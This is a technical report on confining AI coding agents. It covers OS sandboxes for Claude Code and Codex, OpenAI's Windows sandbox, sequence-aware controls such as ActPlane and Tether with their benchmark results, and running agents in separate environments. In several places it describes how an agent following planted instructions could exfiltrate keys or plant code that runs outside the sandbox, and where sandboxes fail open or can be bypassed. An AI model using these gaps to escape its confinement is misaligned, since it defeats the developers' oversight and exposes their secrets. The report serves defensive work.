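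Either product's default limits would stop the malicious build script from altering the shell's configuration file, because that file is outside the project. The script could still read the developer's SSH key, since both sandboxes let commands read most of the disk, but it couldn't send the key anywhere unless someone had given the command network access.

macOS can confine an agent with Seatbelt, which is built in, so developers have nothing to install. Codex writes a profile listing what a command may do and passes it to a system program called `sandbox-exec`, which starts the command under those rules. Seatbelt checks a symbolic link's target as well as its location. If a cleanup followed links from the project to live files outside the writable folders, Seatbelt would therefore block it. However, Willison (2025) found `sandbox-exec` "grossly under-documented", which makes a profile hard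 for outsiders to check.

Linux has several mechanisms, and the products combine them:

- **bubblewrap** is a small program that starts a command with its own view of the disk and network. For Codex, it first makes the whole disk read-only, then makes the workspace writable, and finally makes a few sensitive folders inside the workspace read-only again. It can also put the command in a network namespace with no connection to the outside.
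- **seccomp** is a kernel feature that filters system calls. A process gives the kernel a list of calls to refuse, and the list also applies to its subprocesses. Codex uses seccomp as a second barrier to network access.
- **Landlock** restricts which files a process can use without changing its view of the disk. Codex relied on it for file limits in November 2025, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), but switched to bubblewrap in version 0.115.

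Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which programs on the same computer use to communicate. A sandboxed command can use a socket to reach a background service with far greater privileges than its own. Anthropic warns that a command with access to Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole host.

Linux also needs more preparation than macOS. Someone has to install bubblewrap, and Claude Code needs a second package to relay network traffic. From version 24.04, Ubuntu's default security policy stops bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's solution exempts only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's guide gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine. Anthropic's is the better choice for a company because it keeps the restriction on all other programs.

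### Claude Code's command sandbox

A developer turns on Claude Code's sandbox by typing `/sandbox`. Shell commands can then write to the working directory and read almost the entire disk, including `~/.ssh` and Amazon cloud credentials. Anthropic suggests adding such folders to a list of denied reads. Commands can't change Claude Code's own settings files, so they can't loosen their limits that way.

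A sandboxed command has no direct connection to the internet. Anthropic describes a socket that carries the command's traffic to a proxy outside the sandbox, and the proxy allows connections only to domains on a list. The list starts empty, and Claude Code asks the developer when a command first needs a new domain. Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, the command can't simply stop it or change its rules.

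Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits work only when used together. With open network access, an agent that follows planted instructions could send out any key it can read. With unrestricted writes, it could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and has network access. An administrator who adds a writable folder should therefore check whether any program outside the sandbox runs files from that folder.

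The sandbox has two approval modes. In one, Claude Code prompts for approval of commands as usual. In the other, sandboxed commands run without a prompt unless they would delete the home directory or a critical system folder. In this second mode, a command can change project files without approval even where the editing tool would have prompted for it.

Several parts of a session remain outside this sandbox:

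| Part of the session | What limits it instead |
|---|---|
| Tools that read, edit and write files | Claude Code's permission rules |
| Tool that fetches web pages | Permission rules; in manual mode, a prompt unless the site is on a built-in list of documentation sites |
| Local MCP servers and hooks | Nothing from the sandbox; they run directly on the developer's machine |
| Control of other applications on the screen | A permission prompt for each application |
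| Commands that a developer or administrator has excluded | The normal permission checks |

The first row matters most for secrets, but a single permission rule can cover both the file tools and shell commands. Claude Code applies a rule such as "never read this folder" to its own tools and adds the folder to the sandbox's limits. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that companies can keep such rules in version control, so every developer on a project gets them.

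Commands also inherit environment variables from Claude Code, including any passwords or keys in them. A separate setting removes Anthropic and cloud provider credentials before a command starts.

Some ordinary tools don't work inside the sandbox. The `docker` command is incompatible, and the test runner Jest can hang because of a helper program that watches for file changes. On a Mac, tools written in Go, including GitHub's `gh`, Google's `gcloud` and the infrastructure tool `terraform`, may fail to verify certificates. Anthropic usually recommends running Docker and the Go tools outside the sandbox. This is awkward because `gcloud` and `terraform` can change or delete production systems, so they need credentials with narrow permissions whether or not they run in the sandbox.

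When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may retry it outside the sandbox with approval. If the sandbox can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. An administrator can turn off both behaviours so that the sandbox fails closed.

### Putting the whole session in the sandbox

Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, a separate open-source package that covers most of what the command sandbox leaves out. Its `srt` command applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to whatever program the developer starts with it. If that program is Claude Code, the limits also cover its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own for fully unattended work and recommends the runtime, a container or a virtual machine instead.

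Wrapping the whole session puts the harness and the agent's commands under the same limits. Those limits must let Claude Code contact its model and write to its configuration folder, `~/.claude`. Without a narrower inner sandbox, any command the agent runs can do both as well.

Write access to configuration is the more serious risk. A session could add a hook or an MCP server that runs without a sandbox the next time someone opens Claude Code normally. On its own, the runtime blocks writes to the project's Git hooks (scripts that Git runs automatically), its list of MCP servers, its folders of custom Claude Code commands and sub-agents, and shell startup files. Claude Code also loads configuration from other places, and Anthropic tells users to deny writes to those themselves.

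The automatic protection is stronger on a Mac. Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so the rules also cover a repository that the agent downloads during the session. On Linux, the runtime lists the protected files once, at launch. The list reliably covers the top level of the project but may miss copies in deeper folders, and it doesn't cover anything the session creates later. After an unattended run on Linux, Anthropic recommends reviewing everything the session created as well as the writable paths.

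The runtime doesn't start if its settings file is empty or invalid. If the default file is missing, it starts with no network access and very few writable folders, so a successful start doesn't prove that the company's settings are in force. The runtime is still a research preview, and its settings format may change. The developer also has to start Claude Code through `srt` unless the company provides a shortcut.

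GitLab, which hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, wraps its own agents in this runtime. These agents run on build machines rather than laptops, but on either one an agent can end up running without a sandbox unnoticed. If a GitLab job lacks the rights to create the sandbox, the agent runs anyway, and the only sign is a warning in the log. GitLab 19.6 added a setting that makes such jobs fail instead. The setting can't guarantee isolation when a project supplies its own container image, because GitLab checks only for a program named `srt`, and the project's image supplies that program.

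### Codex's defaults

Codex turns its sandbox on from the start, so its defaults have to suit people who never open the settings. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains the defaults for a project under version control.

| Default limit | OpenAI's reason | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commands can write in the workspace, except to folders such as `.git` and `.codex` | Codex can edit source code without asking each time, but can't directly change its own settings or the project's Git hooks | Saving a commit writes to `.git`, so it needs further permission |
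| Commands can read most of the disk | Compilers and build tools need libraries and settings from outside the project | Files that contain API keys may be readable |
| Commands have no network access | This blocks direct uploads of anything a command can read | Commands can't download dependencies without further permission |

The second and third limits depend on each other. OpenAI can leave most of the disk readable because a command has no direct way to send the contents out. Turning on network access removes that protection and leaves keys on the disk much more exposed, so a company that allows it should also restrict reads. Codex lets users make specific files or file name patterns unreadable, so a company could hide files containing local secrets without affecting the rest of the project.

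OpenAI says the limits apply to Codex's built-in file operations as well as to the commands it starts. This is broader than Claude Code's command sandbox, though MCP tools still need their own restrictions. Codex recommends a read-only mode when it opens a folder without version control. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but a developer there would have no earlier version to restore after a bad edit.

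OpenAI could have avoided some of these compromises by running commands in a container, where the developer's keys needn't exist. It chose to confine the commands in the developer's existing environment because many developers have built up their laptop's setup over time and change it at will. Reproducing that setup in a container takes work, and some tasks depend on tools that run only on the host.

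Sandboxing the agent on the developer's own machine suits developers' habits. The agent uses the same compilers, installed packages and copy of the project as the developer, so nobody has to maintain a second environment. But the agent can reach everything on the laptop by default, so the sandbox has to exclude the dangerous parts one by one.

### The sandbox OpenAI had to build for Windows

Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap that suits a coding agent. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes how OpenAI built one. In September 2025, Codex users on Windows could either approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or let Codex run everything without restriction.

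The team first considered three mechanisms that come with Windows. AppContainer provides a strong boundary enforced by the operating system, but it is designed for applications that declare in advance what they need. A coding agent may run a shell, Git, Python, a package manager and any other program the task needs, so nobody can write that declaration beforehand.

Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. It can run almost any software and isolates it well. But Codex needs to work on the developer's real project and with their own tools, and the fresh desktop contains neither. Home editions of Windows also don't include Windows Sandbox.

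Mandatory Integrity Control gives programs and files a trust level, and a program can't write to a file with a higher level than its own. Codex could have run commands at the low level and marked the project's files as low too, without needing administrator rights. But any other low-trust program on the computer could then have written to the project, and Wiesen's team judged this too broad a change to the developer's machine.

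#### The first version

The team then built its own sandbox, which was meant never to ask for administrator rights. It based the file limits on security identifiers, the labels Windows uses for users and groups when it lists who may access a file. A program can create an identifier that belongs to no real user. Codex created one called `sandbox-write`, gave it permission to change files in the working directory and explicitly denied it the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders.

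Codex then started each command with a write-restricted token, a record of the process's identity and rights that makes Windows check every write twice. The developer's account must have permission to change the file, and so must at least one identifier on a short list in the token, which includes `sandbox-write`. A build script that tried to alter the developer's shell configuration would pass the first check because the developer owns the file, but it would fail the second because no identifier on the list has permission to change it.

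Network access was harder to restrict. A Windows Firewall rule could have blocked it properly, but adding one generally requires administrator rights, so the team instead changed the environment in which commands ran. It set the proxy variables to an address where no proxy was running, made Git's connections over SSH fail and placed dummy versions of the SSH tools where the shell would find them first.

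This stopped many common tools, and the developer could then approve the connection if the task needed it. But programs can ignore proxy variables, so Wiesen calls these limits "advisory". The team accepted the drawbacks of the file limits, such as slow setup in some projects, but considered the weak network protection serious enough to justify a redesign.

#### Separate users and a firewall

The redesign uses Windows Firewall after all, although it was difficult to write a rule that applied only to the agent's commands. Windows can't match a firewall rule to an extra identifier such as `sandbox-write`. A rule for `codex.exe` wouldn't cover the programs that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the developer's own Python scripts. A rule for the developer's account would block the developer's own traffic too. Blocking a port wouldn't work either, because the agent's web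 traffic uses the same port as everyone else's.

Codex therefore creates two local Windows users, `CodexSandboxOffline` and `CodexSandboxOnline`. The firewall blocks all outgoing traffic from the first and does not restrict the second. A command without network permission, along with any programs it starts, runs as the offline user. Waldrep's separate Linux account for an agent uses the same idea. Codex still applies the write-restricted token, so the file limits work much as before.

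Running commands as another user also blocked access to many of the files that a build needs, because Windows users normally can't read each other's profile folders. The setup program now grants the new users read access to the developer's profile and common system folders. It does this in the background because changing permissions on so many files can be slow. Wiesen describes the list of folders as best-effort.

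The other problem was that Codex, running as the developer, couldn't reliably start a command with a restricted token for a different user. OpenAI therefore added a small program that Codex starts as the sandbox user. This program creates the restricted token and runs the command.

The result has four parts: Codex itself, the setup program, the program that starts commands, and the command. Only the setup program needs administrator rights. Windows users used to stay safe by approving almost every command. Now someone with administrator rights can install the sandbox once instead. This works well for a company that manages its developers' computers, because the IT department can do the installation. Developers who have no administrator rights and no such department are worse off.

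OpenAI published Wiesen's account on 13 May 2026, according to Vaughan's *Inside the Codex Windows Sandbox* (2026). In OpenAI's documentation from June, users can still choose between the "unelevated" sandbox and the "elevated" one, which needs the administrator step. If the unelevated version still works as Wiesen describes, its network limits are only advisory, so a company should check which one each machine uses. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't support native Windows, so developers have to run Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows.

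### What file and network limits leave open

All these sandboxes apply to a process and the programs it starts, but files changed by a command stay on the disk, where other programs can use them. OpenAI gives the example of Prettier, a code formatter. JavaScript projects often keep their own copy of it in `node_modules`, a folder inside the workspace, so a sandboxed command can write to it. If the agent inserts malicious code there, the change may not appear in the list of modified files, because Git usually ignores that folder. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on save, the next save executes the malicious code with the developer's full permissions.

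The sandbox enforced its rules throughout, since the agent wrote only to a permitted folder and the editor ran outside the sandbox. Making `node_modules` read-only would prevent the change but also stop the agent from installing packages. Confining the whole editor, as NVIDIA recommends, would also restrict Prettier. Reinstalling the packages from the registry would remove the altered copy, but this would help only if someone did it before the editor ran that copy.

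OpenAI responds that training and alignment must guide how the model uses its access. That may make such an attack less likely, but it relies on the model's judgement, so a company can't treat it as enforcement. The same gap exists for any project file that a person or an automated job later runs outside the sandbox, including tests and build scripts. Code review catches some changes to these files, but not those in folders that Git ignores.

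A sandbox also doesn't limit what reaches the model's provider. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox. A password in a file can therefore reach the provider unless a rule blocks the agent from reading that file or a gateway removes secrets from what the agent sends.

Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) points out that isolation doesn't govern how a tool uses the access it already has. If GitHub is on the allowlist and the machine has a working login, a sandboxed command can delete a colleague's branch as well as fetch the latest code.

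## Can the operating system enforce rules about sequences of actions?

An ordinary sandbox allows or blocks an operation regardless of what happened before it. If an agent can run `git commit`, it can do so before anyone has tested the code. But many rules for agents concern the order of actions, such as running tests before committing, or the flow of data, such as keeping customer records out of uploads. To enforce these rules, a control has to track what the agent and its subprocesses have already done.

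A control can keep that history at the level of tool calls, as AWS's policy language Dogwood does. According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood can express rules such as "no outside contact after touching confidential data", which AWS's older language Cedar can't because it evaluates one request at a time. But a history of tool calls doesn't include what a script does after it starts. Two research systems from 2026, ActPlane and Tether, track system calls instead.

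### What projects tell their agents

The ActPlane paper, published in June, begins with a study of the instruction files that software projects write for coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md` and `AGENTS.md`. The study found 1,361 policies in 64 repositories. Of those policies, 83% concerned something observable in system actions, and 16% depended on more than one event.

Only about a quarter of the observable policies were complete enough to enforce as written. For example, "Run the tests before committing" doesn't specify which tests. Other rules depend on what the developer has requested, such as a rule against deleting the build cache unless the developer asks for it, and system calls don't contain that request. Someone has to supply the missing details from the project or the task.

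The developers concluded that ActPlane could handle 607 of the policies, or 45%. Many of the rest concern the contents of files, which existing code-checking tools handle better.

### How ActPlane works

ActPlane uses eBPF, which lets an administrator add a small program to a running Linux kernel without changing the kernel itself. The kernel first checks that the program is safe, for example that it can't loop forever, and then runs it whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or a file being opened. Companies already use eBPF for monitoring. Trail of Bits' *Harnessing the eBPF Verifier* (2023) gives the example of osquery, an open-source tool that reports process and file events across an organisation's machines.

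ActPlane's rules can also refuse an action. This one, adapted from the project's examples, requires passing tests before a commit:

```text
source AGENT = exec "claude"

rule passing-tests-first:
  block exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT unless after exec "pytest" exits 0 since write "src/**"
  because "The code has changed. Run pytest until it passes, then commit."
```

ActPlane translates the rule into a compact table for its eBPF program. `AGENT` is a label, a tag that the program attaches to a process and passes on to its subprocesses. A session might then go as follows:

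1. ActPlane labels Claude Code before it starts.
2. The agent edits `src/cart.py` and runs `pytest`. A test fails, so `pytest` exits with code 1, and the rule still forbids a commit.
3. The agent runs a release script that contains `git commit`. In the kernel, a labelled process is trying to start `git` with the argument `commit`, so ActPlane refuses it.
4. A hook gives the model the explanation from the rule's last line.
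5. The agent fixes the code and runs `pytest` again. This time it exits with code 0, and the commit goes through. Any later edit in `src` makes the test run out of date, and the agent has to repeat it.

How well the rule works depends on its wording. An exit code of 0 shows that the command succeeded, but the command may not have run the whole test suite. Because the rule matches a program named `pytest`, it would probably refuse a commit even if the agent had run the same tests through `python`.

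Labels can also follow data. When a process reads a labelled file, it gets the label and passes it to any file it writes. Suppose the password in the log-upload example came from a settings file labelled as secret. The test program would get the label by reading the settings and pass it to `test.log`, and the upload program would get it by reading the log. A rule against sending secret data to outside addresses would then block the upload, even though no program had searched the log for a password.

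ActPlane doesn't track individual bytes, so the log would carry the label even if it contained no password. Labels normally stay in place, so more and more of a long session can become off limits. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this "label explosion", and if everything carries every label, the labels distinguish nothing. In ActPlane, the rule's author can clear a label. *AgentLoupe*, which uses similar labels only for monitoring, limits the spread by starting a new chain with each independent prompt.

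### Does ActPlane improve compliance?

The developers took 38 rules from 15 repositories and had a Codex agent write five sequences of actions for each one. Two of the five complied with the rule, often narrowly, and three broke it, one directly through a tool call, one through a script and one through a file that looked harmless. The developers replayed these 190 sequences under each control and let the tested agent continue for up to five more steps. A language model then judged whether a violation had been "resolved", meaning the control had intervened and the agent had begun working towards compliance.

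| Control | Violations resolved, of 114 | Compliant sequences disturbed, of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each tool call | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls, as in many hooks | 38 | 28 |
| FIDES, which tracks data between tool calls | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 |

ActPlane's developers report that it resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many violations as the three other controls, and 3.2 times as many as a version of ActPlane without explanations. Most of the advantage over the other controls came from violations inside scripts and other files, where the tool-call controls often failed.

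The version without explanations detected almost as many violations as the full version, but only 31% of its detections led the agent to comply, compared with 98% for the full version. This is good evidence that a refusal should include a reason, although the scoring exaggerates the difference. A refusal could stop a forbidden action and still not count as a success if the agent didn't learn what it had done wrong. Many of the rules also only notify the agent, so they have little effect without a message.

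ActPlane still disturbed 24% of the compliant sequences, almost always because a rule was too broad. ActPlane's developers had a model revise the rules that had missed violations, which raised detection from 77% to 95%. But they tested the revised rules on the same sequences that had revealed the mistakes, so the improvement may not carry over to new sequences.

ActPlane caused little slowdown. With 32 rules loaded, it added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent session and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%. No rule fired during these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal.

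In a separate test of 361 workplace tasks, each of which required an unsafe action, an agent without ActPlane did something unsafe in 106. ActPlane prevented 78 of those cases (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The unsafe actions it missed included harmful messages, harmful file contents and changes inside a database or other service. A model wrote the rules for each task from its description, which often named the dangerous file or command, so the result is weaker evidence about mistakes or planted instructions that nobody could foresee when the task began.

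### Tether's trial runs

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries out each command before making its effects permanent. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a disposable layer on top of the disk. A tracing program records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each network request until Tether has checked what the command has done so far. If the policy permits everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the disk. Otherwise it discards them.

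Tether converts the system calls into 11 kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. Their example involves a confidential list of servers and a harmless status report:

| Step | Inferred action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub | Upload of a public file | Allowed |
| Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Copy; the report is now sensitive | Allowed |
| Upload `report.txt` to GitHub again | Upload of a sensitive file | Refused |

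The two upload commands are identical, so a domain allowlist or a hook that examines only the command would treat them the same way. Tether distinguishes them by the file's label, which can be Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. It also keeps a label for the agent's context, meaning everything the model has read. In simplified form, the labels change like this, where `max` picks the more restrictive label:

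```text
Agent reads file f:         context  = max(context, label(f))
Agent writes file f:        label(f) = max(label(f), context)
Program copies a to b:      label(b) = max(label(a), label(folder of b))
Program uploads f:          allow only if max(context, label(f)) = Public
```

Copying a file doesn't change the label on the context, because the contents never reach the model. The agent can therefore copy a confidential file and still upload an unrelated one. Each copy passes the label on, so extra copies don't matter. But in Dogwood, a rule has to specify each copy in the chain, so a longer chain needs another rule. A single broad rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the list would also block harmless files.

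Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved that seven properties hold for any number of actions, including that data labelled Secret never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so a mistake by the model can't produce a false guarantee.

The proofs assume that Tether infers actions correctly, so a proved policy can still protect poorly if Tether misses an action. To look for such errors, the researchers generated random chains of file operations and had another agent try to defeat the system. That agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts against an early version because Tether had missed some ways that Linux programs link files. After fixes, its success rate fell to zero on ten tasks.

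### What Tether's perfect score excludes

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent sessions from two benchmarks. Some sessions contained a hidden harmful task. They compared Tether with an open-source implementation of Claude Code's automated reviewer, and they ran the reviewer both with and without Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Benchmark | Control | Attacks blocked | Harmless sessions blocked |
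|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Automated reviewer | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Reviewer with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Automated reviewer | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Reviewer with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

These sessions include only actions that Tether can model. The researchers left out sessions with background processes or database operations, and sessions that relied on services they couldn't reproduce. They also excluded attacks that depend on the meaning of a change, such as malicious code in a file the agent was allowed to edit. Judging such a change requires reading its content, which they say was necessary in 28% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22% in LinuxArena. This selection favours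 Tether in the comparison, because a model reviewer might catch some attacks that Tether can't recognise.

Tether can block background processes and database access altogether. With that stricter policy, it could intercept a further 36% of sessions in MonitoringBenchHonest and 72% in LinuxArena. But developers routinely have agents start a local web server or query a test database, so a blanket ban would stop a lot of ordinary work.

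The false-positive rates may also be higher on new projects, because the researchers refined the policy on traces from the benchmarks until it no longer blocked too much harmless work. Of the 74 harmless sessions that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected system files. Another 17 involved reading sensitive files, often through a broad text search. Tether treats everything such a search opens as having reached the model, so it can block uploads later in the session.

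### How close are they to a company-wide rollout?

ActPlane and Tether both depend on Linux. A company whose developers use macOS or Windows would have to run their agents in a Linux virtual machine or on a remote server.

*ActPlane* needs Linux 5.8 or later and administrator rights to load, but it then runs the agent under the developer's own account. In the standard setup, the developer starts a session with `sudo -E actplane run claude` instead of `claude`, so a company has to decide whether developers should have those rights.

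To block an action before it happens, ActPlane also needs a kernel feature called BPF LSM. NSA's *SeaBee System Requirements*, written for another eBPF tool, notes that Ubuntu 24.04 includes this feature but leaves it off by default. Without it, ActPlane can only notify the agent or kill the process after the operation. That may be soon enough to stop a commit, but not to prevent a file from being deleted. Compatibility is also a concern, because Toyoda and colleagues had trouble loading ActPlane.

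Tether is further from routine use. Its tracing program slowed the experiments considerably, and it decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services used in them. Using it with real encrypted sites would probably require the same certificates and exceptions as other TLS interception.

Writing the rules may be harder than installing either system. A model translated all 607 suitable policies into ActPlane's language for about three cents each, and all of them compiled. But a rule can compile without matching its author's intention, and such rules caused most of ActPlane's false alarms. ActPlane lets an administrator set rules that an agent can add to but can't weaken, so a poor rule written by an agent could block too much work without removing the company's protections.

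Tether's policy has 24 rules shared across all tasks, but the researchers also set file labels and permitted sites for each task. They compare the job to writing practical policies for SELinux, an older Linux access-control system, which took the security community about five years. A company is unlikely to set labels and sites for every request a developer types, so it would need labels that work for a whole project.

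Dogwood covers fewer actions but is easier to try, because it works on tool calls and needs no kernel changes. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that records what a rule would have blocked, so a company can find bad rules before they interrupt anyone. Some rules about order don't need a control on the agent. For example, a code-hosting service can block a merge until the change passes the service's own test run, whether or not the agent tested the code before committing it.

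## When is it better to run the agent in a separate environment?

A sandbox on a developer's laptop has to block the agent's access to the many keys and private files already on the machine, so an oversight can expose a secret. A separate environment starts almost empty, and the company adds only what the task needs. Forgetting something there is more likely to break a build than to expose a secret.

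### Four places to run an agent

A container is a group of processes that has its own files and network but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A hosted developer workspace is a container or virtual machine in a data centre, and a developer connects to it from an editor or browser. A build runner runs automated jobs such as tests, often in a new container for each job.

The start times below are rough, because they depend heavily on the size of the environment and on whether one is already waiting.

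| Environment | What it shares with the laptop | What a compromised agent could reach | Typical start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container on the laptop | The kernel and any folders someone mounts | Mounted folders, credentials passed in and permitted sites; the whole laptop if the kernel has a flaw | About a second once the image is downloaded |
| Virtual machine on the laptop | The hardware and any shared folders | Shared folders, credentials passed in and permitted sites | Around a second for a minimal "microVM", up to a minute for a full system |
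| Hosted workspace | Only what the developer uploads or synchronises | The repository, the workspace's credentials and whatever its network allows | Seconds if it is already running, often minutes if it is new |
| Build runner | Nothing | The job's code and tokens, and any server the runner can contact | Seconds to minutes, including the queue and setup |

The shared kernel matters most in a data centre. In notes on a 2026 conference talk, AI Engineer warns that an agent that escapes its sandbox on a shared cloud machine could expose another user's data. gVisor, an open-source program from Google, can reduce this risk without a full virtual machine by handling most system calls itself and passing only a small set to the real kernel. Snowflake's *Rebuilding Snowpark's Execution Sandbox with gVisor* (2026) describes how the data company replaced a list of permitted system calls with gVisor.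 Engineers had to keep extending the list as customers' Python packages failed, and some packages needed calls that were too dangerous to allow. But under gVisor, a memory-heavy Python job created more than 500 times as many memory regions as before, which exceeded a Linux limit and caused a crash.

A separate kernel doesn't protect a shared folder. Containers for local development usually mount the project from the laptop, and Anthropic warns that an agent can modify code in any project folder it can write to. If the agent altered the project's copy of Prettier, as in OpenAI's example, the developer's editor could run the altered copy outside the container.

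It is safer for the agent to work on its own copy of the repository and submit a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before merging. OpenAI's hosted version of Codex works this way. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, OpenAI's Matin called this close to the safest practical arrangement. He thought the important boundary was between the agent's environment and the place where its output will eventually run.

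### What the developer gains

The main benefit of a separate environment is that an agent can work unattended with less risk. Anthropic publishes an example development container with a firewall that blocks unapproved connections, and says a setup like this supports running Claude Code with permission prompts off. GitLab's command-line agent approves its own tool calls when it runs without a person, and GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises using that mode only in a controlled environment, such as a development container. A hosted environment also lets the agent keep working after the developer closes the laptop.

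A disposable environment limits how long damage lasts, because the company can delete it and create another. Deleting it doesn't have to erase the agent's progress. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* describes how OpenAI's toolkit for building agents saves snapshots, so that a run can continue in a new container if the old one disappears. But a snapshot may also preserve a malicious file, and restoring that snapshot would bring the file back.

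The company also has only one network exit to guard, as in simedw's proxy-only containers. Cloudflare's hosted sandboxes let customers attach a short JavaScript program to a destination such as `github.com`. According to Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), this program can log, change or cancel each request to that site and add a credential the agent never receives.

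A separate environment can also have different rules for setup and for the agent's work. In the hosted version of Codex, the setup phase has network access to install dependencies and can use stored secrets. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless someone has enabled internet access for that environment. This avoids most allowlist failures during installation, but an offline agent that finds a package missing partway through its work can't download it. Setup also needs protection, because a malicious package that runs code during installation could reach the secrets and the network.

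### What the developer loses

Developers' own agents often depend on personal tools and settings that nobody has written down. Octopus Deploy, which makes deployment software, points out that much of what a local agent does may rely on MCP servers inside the developer's editor, which aren't available elsewhere. The same problem affects private configuration, such as a company certificate or a login for an internal package registry. Someone has to identify each missing item and decide whether the agent should have it.

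Recent work may be missing too. An agent that starts from the copy on a code-hosting service won't have changes the developer hasn't pushed. Claude Code can bundle and upload the local repository when a developer starts a cloud session from the command line, but this leaves out unsaved edits because they aren't on the disk. Debugging is also harder because a debugger on the laptop must connect to the remote environment to inspect a program there.

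Some products reduce the loss by keeping a local project and synchronising it with a virtual machine. With Docker's version, the developer runs `sbx run codex` in the project folder. Docker handles the sign-in on the laptop, so the developer's browser works as usual. The virtual machine has its own copy of Docker's background service, so an agent can build and run containers without access to the laptop's. This solves a problem with Claude Code's command sandbox, where the `docker` command doesn't work.

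NVIDIA says that one command runs Claude Code or Codex unmodified in OpenShell, with "zero code changes". The agent program may stay the same, but the developer starts it differently, and a project that depends on tools on the developer's laptop may still need work.

### Firms with hosted workspaces and firms with laptops

Developers who already work in hosted workspaces may barely notice that the agent runs in a separate environment. The project, compilers and debuggers are already there. An administrator can change the workspace's image and network rules centrally, while developers keep using the same editor and commands.

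Running the agent in a separate workspace protects the developer's laptop, but not everything in the workspace. If the agent runs there under the developer's account, it can use the same source code and logins as the developer. A company that wants to separate the agent's access from the developer's needs a second workspace for the agent, with narrower credentials.

Anthropic's cloud sessions use this kind of split. They run in virtual machines with a default allowlist, and a separate proxy holds the developer's GitHub token and issues limited credentials for the repository. A company can send sessions to its own infrastructure instead, but then it has to provide the isolation, network rules and Git credentials itself.

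If a company's developers work on laptops, someone has to reproduce each project's environment before the agent can run in a separate one. A team can store a development container's definition in the repository, but Anthropic calls this a convention, not an enforcement boundary, because Claude Code also runs without the container. To prevent that, the company needs device-management software that blocks Claude Code outside the approved environment. The company should first get every project working in a container, because otherwise the block will stop some developers from using Claude Code on their projects.

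### GitLab's sandbox for Duo agents

GitLab had a head start because its customers already use runners for automated jobs. Its Duo Agent Platform runs agents on runners too. GitLab calls each multi-step agent job a flow.

According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the runner first loads a container image, which by default includes `srt`, Anthropic's sandbox runtime. It then checks that `srt` is present, writes a settings file, tests whether it can create a sandbox and starts the flow inside the sandbox.

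The flow can write to its working directory and a temporary folder, but can't read SSH keys or change the sandbox's own settings. The sandbox's network rules always let it contact `localhost`, the machine that hosts the runner's container, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs Duo workflows. Nobody can remove these destinations, so a company should keep sensitive services off the host machine.

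A GitLab administrator can add allowed domains for every project and choose whether projects may add their own. In "flexible" mode, GitLab combines the project's allowed domains with the administrator's. In "strict" mode, it ignores the project's allowed domains, though the project can still block more domains.

A recommended list of more than 100 domains for package registries and development tools is also available but off by default. It includes public code-hosting and cloud-storage sites. GitLab warns that the agent could use them to send data out. A company that needs only Python packages would be much safer adding just the registry's two domains.

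#### Runs without protection

If the image lacks `srt` or the job can't create the namespaces that `srt` needs, the flow by default runs unprotected, with only a warning in GitLab's job log. The network settings then have no effect, and the agent can contact any server the runner can reach.

GitLab 19.6 has a setting, "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable", that makes such jobs fail. It applies to every project in the group, and a project can't override it in its own configuration. Failing closed is the better choice for any company that relies on the sandbox, because people notice a failed job but may miss a warning in a successful one.

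Failing closed is practical only if the sandbox works with the rest of the system. In June 2026, GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) reported that new and uncustomised projects couldn't start flows with sandboxing on. A change to the default configuration required a connection type that the sandbox's proxy didn't support. GitLab fixed the fault, but an administrator under pressure to restore service might have been tempted to turn the sandbox off.

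The hardening can also conflict with a company's private configuration. GitLab makes these jobs ignore the machine's general Git settings. GitLab says this can cause a job on a self-managed site with its own certificate authority to fail while downloading the repository, before the agent starts.

#### Testing the rules

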